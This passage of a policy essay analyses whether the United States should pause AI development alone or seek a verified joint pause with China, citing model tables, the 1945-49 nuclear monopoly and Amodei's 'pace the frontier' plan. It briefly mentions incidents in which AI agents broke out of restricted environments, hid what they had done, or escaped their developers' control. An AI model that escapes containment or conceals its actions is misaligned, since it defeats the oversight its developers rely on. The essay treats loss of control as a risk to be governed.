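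Sharing evidence from smaller incidents is a safer way to persuade a government. In 2024 the American negotiators had to argue mostly about what AI might do, and the Chinese officials could dismiss their concerns as theoretical. Now both countries can study cases in which agents broke out of restricted environments or tried to hide what they had done. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first goal for the dialogue is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. This could persuade Chinese officials that loss of control is a practical problem. It could also show American officials that their own companies might lose control of superintelligence after winning the race to build it.

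Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more at present than the modest results of the September summit. If Chinese leaders came to share the despair that Remler describes, a joint limit would appeal more to them but less to Americans who expected to win.

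Trump and Xi have said they will meet for a fourth time this year at the December G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. They will also have to deal with the chip dispute and a trade truce that runs out in January, which will leave less attention for AI. But the meeting would be a good time to explain what they mean by joint guardrails. Even a very high cap on training compute, if the guardrails included one, would be the first US-China limit on AI development, and the two countries could lower it later.

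## How the two routes compare, and whether a lead helps an agreement

Gan simulates a pause by the leader alone and a pause by both countries under the same assumptions. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, the follower starts six months behind, and a country that pauses continues its safety research. The table shows the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe.

| What the countries do | If the first to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other | If both finish takeoff |
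|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | — |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the middle column, a 12-month agreement is only two points better than a 12-month pause by the leader alone. The leader does the same safety research either way, and it still finishes takeoff first after pausing alone because its research is much faster than the follower's once it restarts. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. A leader acting alone has to restart after 12 months or be overtaken, while two countries that both pause can wait another year. Most of the benefit comes early. Extending a joint pause from 36 to 48 months lowers the risk only from 2.3% to 1.5%.

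The figures for joint pauses assume that both countries keep their word. Suppose that an attempt at a 24-month agreement either succeeds or collapses at once into a race. Trying for it is then safer than pausing alone only if its chance of success is at least

(80 − 29) / (80 − 7) = 70%

Nothing in the talks so far justifies assuming odds that good. But if the leader could still pause alone for a year after a failed attempt, trying would not add to the risk. So a government can reasonably try for an agreement at much lower odds if the attempt leaves its lead intact.

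### What happens to the country that finishes second

In the middle column, the first country to finish takeoff is again assumed to end the danger from the other's AI. Without this assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower learns about safety more slowly and still takes its own AI through the most dangerous part of takeoff.

Both routes need this assumption, but an agreement offers a better way to remove the need for it. Its parties could settle in advance what the second country must do, such as matching the leader's safety research, whereas a leader that paused alone would face a rival that had promised nothing. Even in the middle column, matched research would lower the risk from 27% to about 21% for a 12-month joint pause, and from 7% to about 4% for a 24-month one. Gan does not report how matched research would change the 79%, but for a leader pausing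 alone, the 94% falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate.

The comparison holds up fairly well if takeoff is slower. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 26% risk, compared with 49% for the best pause the leader can take alone.

### Does a lead bring a rival to the table?

Anthropic argues that productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". It regards a lead as a prerequisite for favorable terms from authoritarian states. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the American lead, partly to buy time and partly for leverage in negotiations. They also recommend diplomacy and work on verification.

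A lead could make an agreement easier to reach. A follower that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from a freeze. The leader has things to offer, such as access to its models. It can also negotiate patiently if it isn't afraid of being overtaken.

The opposite claim is that pursuing a lead convinces the rival that limits are a trap, as Sullivan says Chinese officials already suspected in Geneva. If a country tightens its chip controls, announces that it must stay ahead and then proposes that everyone slow down, it is acting just as it would if it only wanted to lock in its advantage. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called this an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. State media would probably have criticised almost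 any American proposal, but this one did combine a slowdown with chip controls.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, so his concern is the size of the lead. A modest lead protects the leader from being overtaken, but if the lead becomes overwhelming, it threatens the follower, which may then hurry, hide its work or turn to sabotage.

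### A lead in the agreement game

Gan's agreement game, in which two countries pay for enough monitoring to deter secret breakouts, supports both claims. A lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. The followers in this table are all six months behind the leader but differ in compute.

| Follower's research compute, compared with the leader's | Response window at the start | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
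|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | Cooperation never starts |

Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first follower in the table. A longer lead in capability can make up for a smaller one in compute. If the follower learns nothing from the leader's work, an agreement can begin when the follower is 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months behind with half, or 11.6 months behind with an equal amount. If monitoring cost half what Gan assumes, an agreement could also begin with a follower that had equal compute and was six months behind.

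Two countries with equally capable models have no lead to act as a buffer against cheating, so whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. Whether their agreement lasts then depends on how large a head start would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no affordable amount of monitoring makes the agreement work. If 12 months is needed, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

But a lead may also change how much each country expects to get. Suppose that the leader expects 55% of the control over the future, instead of the half in Gan's main example. Cooperation is then worth less to the follower:

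0.9 × (1 + 0.45 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.32

That is down from 2.5, while a breakout that nobody answers is still worth 3.2. The follower is therefore more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, so the shortest response window that supports cooperation rises from 6.89 months to 8.94. The last date at which the agreement can be supported moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60% it moves to month 2.9, and by the same formulas the agreement could not begin if the leader expected more than about 62%.

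Gan does not link the two effects, so the game doesn't show which is larger, but his formulas allow a rough comparison. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial response window from 12 months to 14.9, which would let an agreement begin even if the leader expected 65% of the power. A wider lead therefore helps if it adds months without greatly changing how the two countries expect to divide power. That might be realistic with ordinary technology, but it is much less so if both governments think that whoever gets superintelligence first will control nearly everything.

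The game also suggests that a leader should be careful about seeking favorable terms. If the follower expects 55% and the leader 45%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. The response window is as long as before, but the follower has more to lose by cheating. A leader that wants a lasting agreement might therefore do best to build a lead and then give up some of the power it could bring. The offer would still face the commitment problem, since nobody could easily enforce it afterwards.

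### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That was a far larger lead than any country has in AI, and the United States tried to negotiate from it.

American officials disagreed from the start about whether the atomic monopoly would help them in negotiations. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, warned President Truman in September 1945 that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop work on bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. That month Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at a conference in London. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important, and the conference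 ended without agreement.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb, and would inspect other nuclear work. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the whole system was working. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

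The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and controls would come later. Soviet officials objected that Baruch's plan would open their mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. They expected the authority to have a pro-Western majority, and without a veto they could not stop it from acting against them. Even if the United States gave up its bombs, it would still know how to make them, and the Soviet Union would not. At the end of December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then kept it from taking effect.

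This fits the claim that a follower sees limits as a trap, but it doesn't prove that the monopoly caused the refusal. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb. The United States might also have done better with other terms, such as Stimson's direct offer. The episode shows more clearly that a complete monopoly was not enough to get an agreement.

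American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. He believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough in its own territory and in Eastern Europe. Spies also gave it the design of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, although the CIA had estimated that July that it would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest.

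Groves relied on a scarce input, uranium, and gave too little weight to substitutes and theft. A leader that counts on chip controls to preserve its lead could make the same mistake. Advanced chips are harder to make than uranium is to mine, so the controls may last longer, but the leader could easily be just as wrong about when they will fail.

The superpowers did reach agreements later. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size. So a lead did not rule out every agreement. By 1963, though, each country could do the other terrible harm, and each could detect the banned tests without sending inspectors.

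AI differs from the atomic bomb in some ways that make an agreement more likely. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up a weapon the United States already had, while a pause now would stop both countries before either had superintelligence. An atomic bomb also could not escape the control of the country that built it. If Chinese leaders come to believe they could lose control of their own AI, they will have a reason to stop that Stalin never had.

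Time is the main difference in the other direction. More than six months passed between Baruch's speech and the vote, about as long as the whole American lead in AI today. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years, so the United States could have made a second offer. A country that waited to negotiate until its lead in AI was largest would probably be negotiating late in takeoff, when a failed attempt might leave no time for another.

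### Measures for one route or both

A government that doesn't know which route will work can begin with measures that help with both.

| Measure | Effect on a lead | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and research from theft | Lengthens it | Gives more time to answer cheating |
| Tracking chips | Exposes smuggling | Gives inspectors a list to check |
| Power to slow domestic companies | Lets the leader use it for safety | Lets a country keep its promise |
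| Open publication of research | Shortens it | Makes work easier to check and safety methods easier to share |
| Access for a rival's inspectors | Risks exposing secrets | Makes cheating harder |
| A secret national project | May lengthen it | Makes promises of restraint hard to believe |
| Limits on chip sales | Lengthens it | Disputed |
| Longer tests before release | Disputed | Gives both sides practice in testing, but doesn't slow research |

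Security and chip tracking are the best candidates for early action. In Gan's model, anything that makes the follower catch up more slowly lengthens both the pause a leader can take alone and the response window under an agreement. Security can interfere with inspections, but chip tracking does so less. A government that starts tracking chips now will also have better records if negotiators later need to know how many exist.

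Fist and colleagues look for measures worth taking even if AI research turns out to be hard to automate. They reject any that would systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, or that would concentrate power in a few firms. Their 23 measures include some meant to extend the lead and others meant to prepare for an agreement. They don't claim to know whether slowing down would do more good than harm.

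The argument about chip sales is harder to settle. Limits on sales reduce the compute available for a secret breakout, but they are also one of China's main grievances, and they encourage China to make its own chips, which don't appear in foreign companies' sales records. The limits are useful in a negotiation only if the United States might relax them. It could, for example, offer to sell China more chips if the chips report their location and stay in inspected data centers. China would then have more compute, but less of it would be hidden. That would shorten an American lead but could still make an agreement safer.

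Testing models for longer before release might shrink the leader's advantage less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about that much longer to copy it. The article also predicts that limits on American compute or research methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If so, slowing American research would also slow some Chinese research, even without a treaty.

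Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing hardware. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and thinks this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. By Gan's formula, nine times the compute makes research only three times as fast, still a large margin. Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its chips in one project while American companies could not, and that export controls could fail. Either would reduce the margin just when the United States was relying on it.

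### Amodei's attempt to combine the routes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes slowing AI development without giving up the American lead. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

The first step is for every leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would watch how a company trains its models, test the finished ones, report incidents, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and he says in his November sequel that it has begun working with such evaluators.

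In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. In the third step, democratic governments would seek whatever coordination with authoritarian ones they can verify. In the sequel, Amodei describes this step as pursuing cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

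The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the SALT missile agreements. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data center can see whether the AI inside is training its successor or answering users' questions. Inspectors inside could learn more, but this monitoring would be far more intrusive than SALT's.

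The plan's main strength is that its first two steps are useful whatever China does. Evaluators would give the US government evidence of danger, and common limits would let American companies slow down together. If China then agreed to slow down, the United States would already have some of the people and rules it needed to comply.

Critics attack the plan from opposite directions. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with President Trump, who rejected the slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins. The best answer to this argument comes from the estimates by ChinaTalk and Parrack, which suggest that the United States can slow somewhat and stay ahead. They give less reason to expect this if the slowdown is long or if the controls on chips and copying fail.

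In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit agreed among the leading companies could protect them from newer competitors as well as the public from AI. Outside evaluators reduce this problem only if the companies can't choose friendly ones or ignore their findings. In his sequel, Amodei also proposes laws on risk assessment, audits, evaluators and speed limits.

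Amodei thinks a company can raise the industry's standards most effectively when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The same may be true of countries. A lead could give the United States more influence over safety but also prompt China to spend more on catching up.

The New Indian Express criticizes combining the routes most directly, objecting that Amodei's essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. It cites the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a laggard may speed up when the leader pauses. According to the newspaper, the laggard in that model stops speeding up when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't make it more afraid. Yet the newspaper counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with China. The two aims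 are compatible, since a lead can protect a country that slows down. But Amodei's plan gives China few reasons to think that it would be better off slowing down too. Detailed evidence of how American agents escaped their developers' control might give China such a reason without giving away much of the lead.
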